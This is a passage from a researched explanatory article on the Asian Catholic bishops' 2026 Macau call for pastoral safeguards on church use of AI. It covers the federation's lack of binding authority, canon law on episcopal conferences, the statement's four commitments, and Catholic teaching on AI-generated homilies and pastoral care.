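# The Asian Catholic bishops' 2026 call for safeguards on church use of AI

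## Who issued the call, and whom does it bind?

Catholic bishops, priests and communication workers from across Asia met in Macau from 27 to 31 October 2026, and their concluding statement called for safeguards on the Church's own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Social Communication (FABC-OSC) of the Federation of Asian Bishops' Conferences (FABC) organised the meeting, and the press reported the call on 1 November. The call has no legal force. The participants want the bishops of each country to set rules that suit local conditions, but those bishops are free to decline.

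The participants called for "pastoral safeguards", meaning rules or practices that limit or guide AI use in church work such as preaching, teaching, counselling and publishing. The AI a parish is most likely to encounter is a chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most chatbots run on a language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A priest can ask a chatbot for a homily, the sermon at Mass, and get a fluent draft in seconds, but it may be inaccurate. The participants also worried about deepfakes, which are pictures, recordings or videos made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not, such as a bishop appealing for donations to a swindler's account.

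### The federation and its communications office

The FABC describes itself as a voluntary association of episcopal conferences. An episcopal conference is the standing assembly of the Catholic bishops of a country or territory, such as the Philippines or Japan.

The bishops who founded the federation deliberately gave it no power over them. About 180 of them met in Manila in November 1970, during a visit by Pope Paul VI, and Cardinal Justinus Darmojuwono of Indonesia proposed a permanent secretariat. Some bishops feared it would burden small churches, and the presidents of the national conferences feared for their autonomy. According to Vimal Tirimanna's *A Brief History of the FABC* (2013), Darmojuwono won them over by making clear that the new structure would not have authority over the conferences. The plan they adopted described the secretariat as "a service agency with no juridical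 competence to issue directives" to them.

The Japanese bishops still voted unanimously against the idea, and the Asian bishops learned that officials in Rome were wary too, since Rome already had difficulties with the equivalent body in Latin America. Paul VI approved the statutes on 16 November 1972 for a two-year trial, and the federation counts that day as its official start. For its first forty years it had a secretary general at its head and no president. According to Tirimanna, this too was meant to show that its decisions did not bind the member conferences.

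The Federation of Asian Bishops' Conferences has had a president since 2013. Cardinal Filipe Neri Ferrão, archbishop of Goa in India, has held the post since 1 January 2025. Cardinal Pablo Virgilio David of Kalookan, in the Philippines, is vice-president, and Cardinal Tarcisio Isao Kikuchi of Tokyo is secretary general.

The number of conferences in the FABC depends on how one counts India's. *Cardinal Filipe Neri Ferrão officially assumes office as new FABC President* (Lubov, 2025) gives 15 conferences and mentions India's 277 bishops separately, while Tirimanna listed 19 full members in 2013. Indian Catholics belong to three churches with different rites (Latin, Syro-Malabar and Syro-Malankara), and each has its own body of bishops. All three also meet in a joint conference, which *Intervention of Rev. Raymond Leslie O'Toole* (O'Toole, 2010) describes as "non-canonical in nature", a forum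 for unity and shared pastoral problems. Adding these four Indian bodies to the other 15 gives Tirimanna's total of 19.

The territory runs from Pakistan to Japan and from Central Asia to Timor-Leste, and excludes the Middle East. The Chinese Regional Bishops' Conference, despite its name, is Taiwan's conference. Places with fewer than three dioceses can only be associate members. Hong Kong, Mongolia, Nepal and Macau, the host of the October meeting, are associate members for this reason.

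Specialised offices do much of the federation's practical work, each under a small group of bishops, one of whom chairs it. The FABC-OSC handles communications. Interaksyon's *Filipino prelate named Asian bishops' communication chief* (2025) lists its main duties as overseeing Radio Veritas Asia, a Catholic broadcaster based in Quezon City, and working with the Dicastery for Communication, the Vatican's media department. The office has also long held an annual Bishops' Meet. The federation published the papers of the twelfth meet in 2008, and the Macau gathering was the 2026 edition.

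The office's chairman is Bishop Marcelino Antonio Maralit Jr. of San Pablo, a diocese in the Philippine province of Laguna. The federation's Central Committee, which consists mainly of the presidents of the member conferences, approved his appointment in March 2025, and his term runs to the end of 2027, according to Radio Veritas Asia's *Bishop Maralit Jr. named as FABC Chairman for Social Communication* (2025). He replaced Cardinal Sebastian Francis of Penang, Malaysia, who had resigned. Maralit has chaired the Philippine bishops' own communications commission since 2019, and in April 2026 he became a member of the Vatican's communications department, according to Manila Bulletin's *Pope Leo appoints Tagle, 2 other Filipino bishops to Vatican communications body* (2026). These posts give him many ways to persuade other bishops, but the chairmanship gives him no authority over them. In its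 letter appointing Francis to the post, which appears in Catholic Sabah's *Bishop Sebastian Francis of Penang, Malaysia* (2023), the federation defined the role as a shared responsibility "for the service of the episcopal conferences in Asia".

### Whose statement it is

Press reports credited the call to the whole federation. Damicog (2026), in *Asian bishops urge safeguards on artificial intelligence use*, first reported that the FABC had called on church leaders across the region, then quoted Maralit at length. Later the same day, AsiaNews published the statement itself in *Communicating Christ in Asia in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where the speakers are "bishops, priests, religious [members of religious orders], lay communication leaders from across Asia". The lines about Asia's "digital wounds" that Damicog attributes to Maralit also appear in this text, where "we" refers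 to the whole meeting.

The participants introduced the statement as the fruit of their own prayer and discussion, and in that introduction they did not claim the authority of the FABC's Central Committee or of the member conferences. The shorthand is understandable, since the FABC-OSC is part of the FABC and its chairman receives his post from the Central Committee. The wording of the commitment is also more modest than the headline. According to Damicog, the FABC-OSC committed itself to "encouraging episcopal conferences to establish pastoral safeguards", which leaves each conference to decide whether to establish them.

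*Macau's 450-year missionary legacy meets digital age* (Monthienvichienchai, 2026) calls the gathering a "continental assembly", which sounds like a formal session of the federation. AsiaNews more accurately calls it a seminar. On the closing day, 31 October, Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle, a senior Vatican official, presided at a large Mass in the city for the 450th anniversary of the diocese of Macau. His visit connected the two events but did not make the statement a Vatican document. The 1 November date is when the reports appeared, a day after the meeting closed.

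The plenary assembly, the federation's highest authority, can speak for all its members. It meets about every four years, and only bishops who are official members may vote. Tirimanna quotes the theologian Miguel Marcelo Quatra as saying that the final declarations of plenary assemblies carry the most authority, followed by the documents of bishops' institutes and other meetings. The Macau statement belongs to the second group.

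The plenary assembly had met three months earlier, in Jakarta, from 20 to 26 July 2026, and FABC (2026) published the speeches and the final message. In the opening address, Ferrão listed AI among the forces reshaping Asian societies. The final message, which Ferrão signed for the members of the assembly, is about synodality, the practice of running the Church through listening and shared decision-making. It refers to "rapid technological change" but contains no request for AI safeguards and no position on church use of AI endorsed by the full federation.

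Even a call with more weight would not have been legally binding. The FABC states on its website that its decisions are "without juridical binding force" and that accepting them is "an expression of collegial responsibility", meaning that bishops choose to act together. The Jakarta assembly also approved revised statutes, which take effect only after the Holy See, the Church's central government in Rome, confirms them. There is no sign that the revisions would make FABC decisions binding. Cardinal Oswald Gracias, who presented the amendments, told the delegates, "We are not proposing anything fundamentally new", according to Radio Veritas Asia's *FABC Approves Revised Statutes to Strengthen Synodal Governance in Asia*.

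### Who can make a binding rule

Binding rules fall under the Code of Canon Law, the legal code of the Latin Church, to which most Catholics belong. It gives episcopal conferences limited power to legislate.

A bishops' conference makes law by issuing general decrees, which canon 29 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* calls "laws properly speaking". Canon 455 allows a conference to issue one only where the Church's universal law provides for it or where the Holy See has given a special mandate, either on its own initiative or at the conference's request. The English translations in Canon Law Ninja's *Canon 455* and on IntraText, an online library, differ in wording but agree on the substance of this rule. Under the canon's second paragraph, two thirds of the members with a deliberative vote (one that counts towards the decision) must approve the decree at a plenary meeting. The decree becomes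 binding only after the Holy See has reviewed it and the conference has then formally published it.

In the United States, for example, the Latin-rite bishops approved norms on installed lay ministries in November 1999, and the responsible Vatican department then gave its consent, according to *Complementary Norms*, the compilation by the US bishops' conference (USCCB). They could legislate on this because canon 230 lets conferences set the age and qualifications for those ministries. No similar provision exists for AI. The closest in the 1983 Code is probably canon 831, under which conferences set conditions for clergy who discuss Catholic doctrine on radio or television, and only a generous reading would extend it to a chatbot. A conference that wanted a binding decree on AI in general would almost certainly have to ask Rome for a mandate.

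Where a conference has no such power, canon 455 leaves authority with the individual diocesan bishop, whose competence "remains intact" (Sitarz 2024, *The Scope of the Legislative Power of the Conference of Bishops*). Neither the conference nor its president can act in the name of all the bishops unless every one of them consents. Under canon 391, in the IntraText translation, a diocesan bishop governs his diocese "with legislative, executive, and judicial power". He must exercise the legislative power himself, but he may delegate administration to his deputies.

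As bishop of San Pablo, Maralit could forbid his priests to preach homilies written by a chatbot, and they would have to obey. His role as chairman of the FABC-OSC does not allow him to impose that rule on any other diocese.

This is why the participants in Macau could only ask. An office of the federation has no authority over the conferences, and the conferences have little over their own bishops. A conference that takes up the request can seek a mandate from Rome and pass a decree, which would be slow but would bind every diocese in its territory. Or it can publish guidelines and rely on each bishop to turn them into rules. This is much easier and more likely, but a bishop who dislikes the guidelines, or never gets round to them, can leave his diocese without rules.

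India's two Eastern churches follow a separate code and make laws through their own synods. A single AI rule for all Indian Catholics would therefore need action by three bodies, or by every bishop separately. Macau has one diocese and no conference of its own, so a rule there would have to come from its bishop, Stephen Lee Bun-sang.

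## What did the bishops say in Macau, and what was new in it?

The participants in Macau called AI a gift from God and listed the damage that digital technology does in Asia. They set one test for the Church's own use of AI, which is that it must serve communion, the Catholic term for the bond that joins believers to God and to one another. They also made four commitments, including the call for pastoral safeguards.

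Most of this was not new. The previous Bishops' Meet, in Hong Kong in December 2025, had already asked bishops' conferences to write guidelines on AI. The main additions in Macau were a promise to support Catholics who make religious content online and far more attention to the people the digital economy exploits. The four commitments do not include the Hong Kong meeting's proposal that the Church build its own AI tools.

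The organisers tied the meeting to *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter to the whole Church) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. For their statement, though, the participants followed an older method, "See-Judge-Act". Joseph Cardijn, a Belgian priest, developed it in the early twentieth century for groups of young workers, and Pope John XXIII recommended it in a 1961 encyclical. A group looks at the facts of its situation, judges them by the Gospel and church teaching, and decides what to do. Cardijn's young workers might find out how many hours the apprentices in a factory worked, ask whether that was just, and agree on what to say to the owner. The Macau statement describes Asia's digital life (see), applies the test of communion (judge), and sets out commitments (act).

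### Asia's promise and its wounds

The participants began with their host city, Macau. Monthienvichienchai recounts that Jesuits such as Matteo Ricci studied Asian languages and philosophies there before travelling further. The participants presented the "digital world" as the next mission territory.

The bishops view AI itself warmly. In the text AsiaNews published, they call it the "catalyst of the fourth industrial revolution" (the present wave of digital technology) and "a gift of God and an opportunity for humanity". They also call it "an important changing of time". The English is unclear, but the Italian version, AsiaNews' *Comunicare Cristo in Asia nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), has *cambiamento d'epoca*, a change of era.

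The participants based their case for optimism on numbers. According to the statement, two thirds of the world's six billion internet users live in Asia, where Catholics are a small minority (11% in the English text, 3% in the Italian). The participants concluded that most Asians will probably first meet the Church on a screen. They repeated Pope John Paul II's 1990 comparison of the world of communications to the Areopagus, where Saint Paul addressed the philosophers of Athens. They added that Christians who speak in this modern Areopagus need technical skill, which must be "grounded in faith, integrity, and compassion".

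Their conclusion is a guess, though a reasonable one. Catholic schools and hospitals also bring many non-Christian Asians into contact with the Church. The statement's next point, that Asia has the world's largest offline populations as well as the most internet users, weakens the conclusion further. A Church that focuses on reaching people online will miss a great many others, most of them poor. The participants saw this problem and called digital access "an urgent matter of social justice".

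They then turned to what they called Asia's "digital wounds":

- trafficking in cyber-scam compounds, guarded sites where criminal gangs force people to defraud strangers online
- online sexual exploitation
- deepfakes "undermining truth"
- "temptations to pursue visibility or replace prayerful preparation with generated content"

The bishops also listed four "hidden costs of AI", citing paragraph 173 of *Magnifica humanitas*: exploitative labour, traumatic content moderation, environmental destruction, and the misrepresentation of Asian cultures and religious traditions. Content moderators look through violent and sexual material so that a company can keep it off a platform or out of an AI system. Damicog's version misprints "content moderation" as "content modernization", which loses the reference to these workers. It also omits "of God" after "a Gift" in the earlier passage describing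 AI.

Several of these harms are not specific to AI. Criminals ran scam compounds and sold sexual abuse online before chatbots became common, and the participants did not claim otherwise, since "digital wounds" is a wider term than harms of AI. The Church could fix little on the list by regulating itself. A bishop can, however, do something about a priest who has a chatbot write his Sunday homily, and this temptation is the only item that the participants admitted as a fault of church people themselves.

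### The test of communion

The participants made their moral judgement in a single sentence, which Damicog attributes to Maralit: technology is "never neutral in practice", efficiency is "never a sufficient measure of moral goodness", and therefore "the Church must ensure that AI is at the service of Communion".

The remark about efficiency addresses the most obvious argument for using AI in a parish, that it saves time. A priest with four chapels and a funeral on Saturday could save several hours with a generated homily. In the participants' view, he also has to ask whether the homily brings his people closer to God and to one another. Parishioners may well feel further from him if they learn that AI wrote it.

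Other uses pass the test easily. Father John Mi Shen, the executive secretary of the FABC-OSC, is also programme director of Radio Veritas Asia, which runs websites in 21 languages. In an interview for Radio Veritas Asia's *FABC Office of Social Communications Organizes Bishops’ Meet in Hong Kong* (2025), he said that the Church already uses AI to translate, transcribe, keep its archives and produce material, and he called it "a blessing" for such a multilingual broadcaster. Translation lets people understand one another who otherwise could not, which is close to the literal meaning of communion. The hard cases are in between, such as a parish chatbot that answers questions at midnight. It might lead a lonely person to the parish or become a substitute for it. To apply the test, a bishop would have to find out how people use the chatbot.

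Cardinal Tagle raised a similar question in remarks that Observador's *Cardeal Tagle alerta para riscos da IA* (2026) reported on the day the meeting closed. His main concern was whether AI's influence serves the common good or people use it to manipulate others and increase inequality. The test in the Macau statement is narrower than Tagle's, which covers the whole of society, and more demanding, because an AI tool could do no harm to the common good and still leave a parish more isolated.

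### The four commitments

Damicog attributes the commitment on safeguards to the FABC-OSC and the other three commitments to "the federation" or "the organization". All four most likely belong to the FABC-OSC, because the meeting was that office's. He mentions no deadline, budget or reporting requirement for any of them.

The office will encourage episcopal conferences to establish pastoral safeguards that suit their own circumstances and agree with Church teaching. It is up to the conferences to write them, and they may decline. Damicog mentions no minimum content, so a conference could answer the call by publishing a page of general advice or by persuading every bishop to ban AI-generated homilies.

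**AI literacy** is the ability to use AI tools critically, knowing what they can and cannot do. The organisers committed to promoting it and to educating people "at all levels" in the critical and ethical use of AI. This is the only one of the four commitments they undertook to carry out themselves instead of encouraging the conferences to do so. They could start at once, since the office oversees a broadcaster that already reaches Catholics in their own languages. This commitment would also be the easiest to check, by seeing whether the courses and programmes appear.

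**Church documents in local languages.** The office will encourage conferences to produce "authentic doctrinal and pastoral resources", including papal documents, and to put them online in local languages. The stated purpose is to help AI platforms represent the Christian faith accurately. This is probably the most expensive of the four for the conferences, because they need people to translate long theological texts and competent reviewers to check them. Whether it would work depends on how AI companies collect and use such texts, which the bishops don't control.

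This remedy is also narrower than the complaint behind it. The participants objected that AI misrepresents "Asian cultures and religious traditions", which would naturally include Buddhism, Hinduism and Islam, but the commitment covers only Christianity. Catholic bishops probably couldn't publish authoritative texts for other religions, but they could have offered to raise the problem together with those religions' leaders. Damicog reports no such offer.

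The office will encourage conferences to "recognize, mentor and integrate" digital creators, people who make videos, podcasts and posts about the faith. Conferences would give them spiritual guidance, encouragement, support structures and networks.

This commitment concerns AI only indirectly. It comes from a broader Church effort to treat the internet as a place where people live, not merely a channel for announcements. A study group of the Synod of Bishops, the body of bishops that advises the pope, quotes the synod's final document, which has the pope's approval and describes digital culture as "an emerging missionary field". In Asia, the practical work had begun before Macau. In July 2026, Radio Veritas Asia's *Catholic Digital Missionaries Across Asia Invited to First Asian Assembly in Manila* (2026) announced a four-day gathering of Catholic influencers at the broadcaster's headquarters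 in Quezon City.

The temptation "to pursue visibility" connects this to the rest of the statement. A creator who works alone depends on the audience and on whatever the platform promotes, and AI makes it easy to produce more and more. A mentor could help the creator resist that temptation. But once a bishops' conference endorses a creator, viewers will reasonably assume that the Church stands behind the videos, and the conference will need to decide what to do when one is wrong or turns out to be a deepfake. Damicog does not report whether recognition would come with any supervision.

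### From Bangkok to Hong Kong

The FABC-OSC discussed AI, among other subjects, at its annual meeting in Bangkok at the end of November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. According to Vatican News' *Asian bishops focus on Christian communication in the digital age*, the final statement described current technological advances as gifts from God that should serve humanity's unity and advancement. The language of gift used in Macau was therefore almost three years old. The bishops in Bangkok also wanted communicators to understand AI and adopt it critically, and they insisted that genuine communication needs the human person.

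Their recommendations in Bangkok were modest. They wanted the Church to use World Communication Day, its annual media day, for training and networking, and members to keep attending the Bishops' Meet to learn about new technology. Vatican News mentions no request for rules on AI.

Two years later, the Hong Kong meeting of 10 to 12 December 2025 was entirely about AI. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and Pastoral Challenges in Asia", and it brought together more than 30 people. Radio Veritas Asia's preview listed only seven bishops among them. More than 15 were priests who worked in communications or diocesan ministries, and the rest included specialists in AI development and fact-checking. At the opening Mass, Cardinal Stephen Chow of Hong Kong invited them to see AI as a "gift from God", according to Light of Truth's *Hong Kong* (2025). Sunday Examiner's *Act to safeguard humanity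 from AI risks* reported that Paolo Ruffini, the head of the Vatican's communications department, said the Church, as a communion of missionary disciples, now faces "a great opportunity and a tremendous responsibility".

The statement from the meeting was less enthusiastic about AI than the cardinal's sermon. In the text published in Radio Veritas Asia's *FABC-OSC Bishops’ Meet Concludes in Hong Kong* (2025), the participants called AI "an expression of human creativity" that offers "both promise and peril", but they did not call it a gift. They quoted Pope Francis, who told G7 leaders in 2024 that AI is "above all a tool", and wrote that it is "neither an existential threat nor a ready-made solution".

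Francis argued that the moral value of a tool depends on the people who make and use it. The Macau line that technology is "never neutral in practice" is compatible with this, but it changes the emphasis. A well-meaning priest who sees AI as a tool might think that his good intentions are enough, but if it is never neutral, he also has to consider what its makers built it to do. For example, a chatbot designed to keep people talking for as long as possible will tend to do so in a parish too.

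The participants in Hong Kong worried mostly about how AI affects relationships between people, or between people and God. Their concerns included "illusions of intimacy", simulated presence, and religious content that distorts doctrine or creates "fake intimacy" with artificial personas. They thought heavy reliance on machines could weaken prayer and reduce the presence of teachers, pastors and parents. They mentioned discriminatory algorithms and environmental effects more briefly.

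The Macau document repeats the Hong Kong meeting's concerns about deepfakes, environmental damage and the threat to prayer, but omits fake intimacy and discriminatory algorithms. It adds scam compounds, sexual exploitation, abusive labour and traumatised moderators. These additions extend the concern beyond the typical victim discussed in Hong Kong, a believer who confides in a machine, to people who may never have used a chatbot, such as trafficked workers in the compounds. The document cites the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, published after the Hong Kong meeting, which suggests that the encyclical accounts for at least some of the change.

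AI was a minor topic at the plenary assembly in Jakarta in July 2026. Ferrão mentioned it in passing, and the FABC papers show that Indonesia's minister of religious affairs, Nasaruddin Umar, named it among the challenges that economics and politics alone cannot resolve. Cardinal Gracias, the pope's envoy, referred to *Magnifica humanitas* in his homily at the opening Mass, but used it to talk about cooperation and peace. Ferrão came closest to the Macau theme when he explained why the bishops had travelled to Jakarta, saying that emails, online meetings and digital platforms "cannot replace physical presence".

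### Hong Kong and Macau compared

The Hong Kong participants proposed eight "orientations" for the Church in Asia. The table compares them with the four commitments that Damicog reports from Macau. His article is short, so the Macau statement may also reflect orientations that have no match in the article.

| Hong Kong, December 2025 | Macau, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop Catholic AI tools based on Scripture, Church teaching and Asian cultures | Not among the commitments |
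| Digitise Church resources so that AI systems use them accurately and responsibly | Repeated, now with local languages and papal documents |
| Combine AI literacy with pastoral, ethical and relational training in seminaries, dioceses, schools and families | Repeated in more general terms, for people "at all levels" |
| Support families and learning between generations | Not among the commitments |
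| Encourage young people in digital innovation for the Church's mission | Partly continued in the support for digital creators, with no mention of age |
| Promote online evangelisation with human oversight and pastoral accountability | No direct match, though safeguards could require both |
| Engage in public policy, and encourage dioceses and conferences to study AI and write guidelines for their own context | Guidelines repeated as "pastoral safeguards", for conferences only; public policy not among the commitments |
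| Work together across the region through the FABC-OSC and national communication offices | Not among the commitments |
| No equivalent | Recognise, mentor and integrate digital creators |

The request that made headlines in November was therefore almost a year old. "Safeguards" is a stronger word than "guidelines" because it implies protection against a danger, but participants in both cities asked for local texts and left the content open. Damicog does not report whether any conference had written guidelines since December. The Hong Kong participants had not asked conferences to report back, which would have let those in Macau say whether any had.

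The Macau version is weaker in one respect, because it names only the conferences and leaves out the diocesan bishops, who could act fastest. The Hong Kong participants addressed both dioceses and conferences. The omission may just be an abbreviation, since a conference that takes up the request will have to involve the diocesan bishops anyway.

The Hong Kong wording also came closer to describing what a good rule would contain. "Human oversight and pastoral accountability" is brief, but a bishops' conference could build on it by naming who checks what the AI produces and who answers for its mistakes. The reported Macau commitment requires only that safeguards fit the local context and Church teaching.

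It is more surprising that the proposal for Catholic AI tools dropped out, because the idea had been gaining support in 2025. At the Hong Kong meeting, a speaker from the local diocese was due to present an application for searching Scripture and Church documents by meaning rather than only by exact words. A month earlier in Penang, the Singaporean communication expert Nicholas Lim had urged Asian dioceses to build reliable Catholic knowledge bases and had recommended tools such as Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers from Church documents. The reports do not explain why the proposal was dropped. Cost is one possible reason. Another is that most people will ask the chatbot they use for everything else about Christianity too, in which case better source texts might reach more of them than a Catholic app would. The Macau commitment on documents fits this second explanation, and it does not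 prevent any diocese from building its own tool.

Public policy may have been dropped for the simpler reason that church leaders were already engaged in it. In August 2026, Cardinal David, the FABC's vice-president, asked for greater transparency and ethical scrutiny of Pax Silica, a proposed AI initiative. He said that AI must strengthen local capabilities and serve the common good, according to Radio Veritas Asia's *FABC Vice President Urges Ethical Scrutiny of AI Project* (2026). Addressing several of the harms on the Macau list, especially trafficking and abusive labour, requires this kind of pressure on governments and companies far more than it requires rules for parishes. The Macau statement covered a wider range of problems than Hong Kong's, but its reported commitments were closer to the Church's own communications work.

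The bishops were due to work on a draft called "Pastoral Guidelines for AI in Asia" on the last day of the Hong Kong meeting, Radio Veritas Asia announced beforehand. Neither the Hong Kong statement nor Damicog's report from Macau mentions the draft. A regional text would have no more legal force than the Macau statement, but it would save work for small churches with few specialists, such as those in Nepal or Mongolia. They could adapt a finished model quickly, whereas the present call asks them to start from scratch.

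## Why does Catholic teaching limit the use of AI in preaching and pastoral care?

Catholic teaching limits AI in preaching and pastoral care chiefly because the Church expects a priest to give people his own faith and company, whether he is preaching on Sunday or sitting with a widow. Popes and Vatican officials argue that a machine has neither to give. They are also wary of AI products because companies build them for their own purposes, and a parish that uses a product takes on some of those purposes. These arguments apply strongly to AI-generated homilies but have little force against using AI to translate a parish newsletter.

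The texts differ in authority. Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas* has the most because it is an encyclical. *Antiqua et nova* (2025) is a doctrinal note by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrine office, and the department for culture and education. The doctrine office also published *Venite ad me* (2026), on handing on the faith, five days before the Macau meeting opened. It classed that text as "considerations", which do not claim to settle the matter. Leo's best-known words on AI homilies are even less formal, since they come from a conversation with the priests of Rome.

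### Why a machine cannot keep someone company

The two departments open *Antiqua et nova* by arguing that "intelligence" means one thing in a machine and another in a person. Their argument, with paragraph numbers, runs like this:

1. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and people exercise it in relationships (10, 16–18).
2. Empathy and real companionship draw on that whole person, including a body and a history of one's own (58, 61).
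3. An AI system has no body and no life story, and works only on data (31–33).
4. It can therefore simulate empathy and companionship but cannot provide them (61, 63).

Paragraph 61 of *Antiqua et Nova* says that true empathy includes grasping the meaning behind another person's silences. The passage is about human relationships in general, but it also applies to pastoral care. A hospital chaplain sitting with a dying man who has stopped talking, for example, has to guess whether the man wants a prayer or would rather be quiet. A chatbot could suggest good words for the chaplain to say, but it has no experience of losing someone.

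Leo makes the same case in paragraph 99 of the encyclical, writing that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain and do not know "from within" what love or work means. The International Theological Commission (2026), a group of theologians attached to the doctrine office, took a similar position in a text its members approved unanimously. According to National Catholic Register's *International Theological Commission*, the commission warned that knowledge cut off from embodied intelligence, and from what one generation teaches the next, can threaten humanity's true good.

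A sceptic will dispute the second premise. The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers pass for a person's. Someone who accepts that test may judge comfort the same way and conclude that it was real if the widow feels better. The departments reject this reasoning in paragraphs 11 and 34, partly because they believe that people who equate intelligence with useful output may start to value one another by output too, and so value an unconscious patient less. That is a reason to dislike the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. A sceptic can reply that a person's worth never depended on intelligence.

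Progress in AI does not by itself answer the Church's objections. When Tornielli wrote in *AI* (2025) that AI "is not capable of thinking", he was following paragraph 12 of the note, where thinking means more than solving hard problems correctly. Other claims in the note concern what machines can do at present. Paragraph 32, for instance, uses the word "currently" when discussing moral discernment, and Leo admits in paragraph 98 of the encyclical that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. The argument about lived experience is likely to last longest, because even a much better model would not have lived through events such as burying a parent.

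Letters and books are a harder problem for the argument about presence. A missionary's letter can comfort someone he is not with, and Catholics have drawn comfort from the writings of dead saints for centuries. The best reply is that a person wrote those words and meant them, but "presence" must then include people who communicate through their writing without being physically there.

Leo concedes in paragraph 100 that simulated advice and friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful", but he fears that users may slowly "lose the very desire to form genuine human connections". He thinks simulated care is especially risky where real relationships are lacking. This prediction could be wrong, since some lonely people may rehearse a conversation with a chatbot and then ring the parish. The departments allow for such uses in paragraph 63 of their note, where they approve of AI that helps people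 connect with one another, but in paragraph 62 they firmly rule out misrepresenting an AI as a person. A parish chatbot with a priest's name and photograph would break that rule even if its answers were good.

### The purposes built into a product

Leo writes in paragraph 9 that technology is never neutral in practice because it takes on the character of "those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". He explains in paragraph 104 that every tool embodies choices through what it measures, ignores and optimises. Good intentions are therefore not enough to make a use of technology good.

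Catholic teaching also holds that efficiency alone does not justify using AI in preaching and pastoral care. In paragraph 92, Leo uses Francis's phrase "technocratic paradigm" for basing decisions only on efficiency, control and profit. In paragraph 112, he warns that people who make efficiency the ultimate measure come to see themselves as projects to optimise.

A priest on the Indonesian island of Flores who asks a chatbot for a homily on the prodigal son may well get a warm text about forgiveness, with a story about a family that could live anywhere. The company wanted its model to please a very large number of people, and a generic text does that. Leo points out that such answers look objective but reflect the cultural assumptions of the people who designed and trained the system (paragraph 100). He compares the danger to the Tower of Babel, whose builders had "a single language, a single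 technology, a single direction" and preferred uniformity to communion (paragraph 7). A thousand parishes preaching from the same model would show the same uniformity on a smaller scale.

The premise that technology is not neutral does not by itself justify limiting AI. Printing presses and microphones are not neutral either, and the Church uses both. A bishop also has to explain which purposes have shaped a particular tool and why they are bad for preaching or pastoral care. Leo lists users among the people who shape technology, so a parish has some say in what the tool becomes. The premise is therefore a better reason to inspect AI products than to refuse them. But inspection is difficult. Leo writes in paragraph 98 that developers do not design every detail of these systems and have only a limited understanding of how they work, and a diocesan office will understand them less.

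Leo also sees some value in saving time. In paragraph 114 he welcomes tools that help people plan and organise their care for one another. Letting AI draw up the altar servers' rota serves something he wants to protect if the priest spends the free afternoon visiting the sick, but not if he spends it on more paperwork.

### Did Francis think AI was just a tool?

The participants in Hong Kong quoted Pope Francis's remark that AI is "above all a tool", whereas Pope Leo writes in paragraph 92 that technology is "not simply a tool". The two popes are mostly addressing different concerns, although their statements sound opposed.

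Francis made the remark to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024 (Vatican News, 2024). In the same speech he told them that "no innovation is neutral" (Catholic News Service, *AI*, 2024). Eight days later he went back over the speech for a Vatican foundation and said that AI "is, and must remain, a tool in human hands" (Holy See Press Office, 2024). Leo's point is that a tool in human hands can still be badly designed. *Antiqua et nova* had already combined both ideas, stating that technology is not neutral (paragraph 36) and that AI is "a tool, not a person" (paragraph 59).

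Francis and Leo still differ somewhat on where moral responsibility lies. White (2024) quotes Francis as saying that the benefits or harm of AI "will depend on its use". Read strictly, this makes the user alone morally responsible. Leo rejects that reading in paragraph 104, where he writes that a system that treats some lives as less worthy is not merely a tool "to be used well". Similarly, though on a smaller scale, an app for preparing for confession would not be a good product if its maker sold what people typed into it, however devoutly they used it.

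### What makes a homily a homily

On 19 February 2026, Pope Leo XIV invited the priests of his own diocese to resist "the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence", in the English text of *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026). According to National Catholic Reporter, he also told them at the closed meeting not to chase "likes" on TikTok.

He gave two reasons. The first was that the brain is like a muscle, and priests who do not use their intelligence will lose it. This reason allows exceptions, since a priest who has preached for forty years will not forget how if he gets help during one difficult week. The second reason, that "AI will never be able to share the faith", allows no exceptions. A homily is an act of sharing faith, which only a believer can do. An AI system does not believe anything, so it cannot give a homily, however sound the text.

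The doctrine office's *Venite ad me* works from a similar idea. Paragraph 1 presents the handing on of faith as an encounter in which Christ draws near to a person, and paragraph 9 begins from John the Baptist as a witness. Paragraph 5 uses an old distinction between *fides qua*, the act of believing, and *fides quae*, the content believed. The document is concerned with the act, while an AI system deals with the content, which suggests a rough limit on its use. A catechist can reasonably ask a chatbot what the Church teaches about purgatory, but still has to show the class why anyone would believe it.

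Monsignor Armando Matteo, the secretary of the office's doctrinal section, said more bluntly in Famiglia Cristiana's *Monsignor Armando Matteo* that relationship and joy, not rules, pass on the faith.

*Venite ad Me* came out of a worry about families. Mares (2026), in *Vatican's doctrine office publishes 'Venite ad Me' on passing on the faith*, quotes its complaint that "ever fewer parents" introduce their children to the Gospel. According to Catholic World Report's *New Vatican document considers the difficulties of passing on the faith today* (2026), the document holds that a new culture now competes with the "traditional structures" that used to pass on the faith. Paragraph 60 of *Antiqua et nova* gives a reason for caution about one tempting remedy, a catechism chatbot for children. It warns that children who get used to chatbots may come to see teachers as mere dispensers of information.

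However, the doctrine office does not rule out encountering faith through a screen. The testimonies in *Venite ad me* include one from a Belgian who was struck by a prayer on TikTok, Mares reports. The story is good evidence that such an encounter can begin online, but it is not evidence about prayers written by AI.

Leo's argument also doesn't by itself rule out a priest reading a generated homily aloud, since the priest who delivers it does believe. It would rule this out only if the words, as well as the voice, had to come from the priest's own prayer and experience. Leo evidently thinks they must, since he told the priests that people "want to see your faith". That standard is demanding, because a priest going through spiritual dryness preaches a consolation he does not feel, and few Catholics would say that he has given no homily.

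### Borrowed sermons

Priests have long borrowed from other people's sermons. Saint Augustine's *On Christian Doctrine* (Book IV) allows a man who speaks well but cannot compose a sermon to memorise and deliver someone else's, provided he deceives nobody. Books of homily aids now serve the same need.

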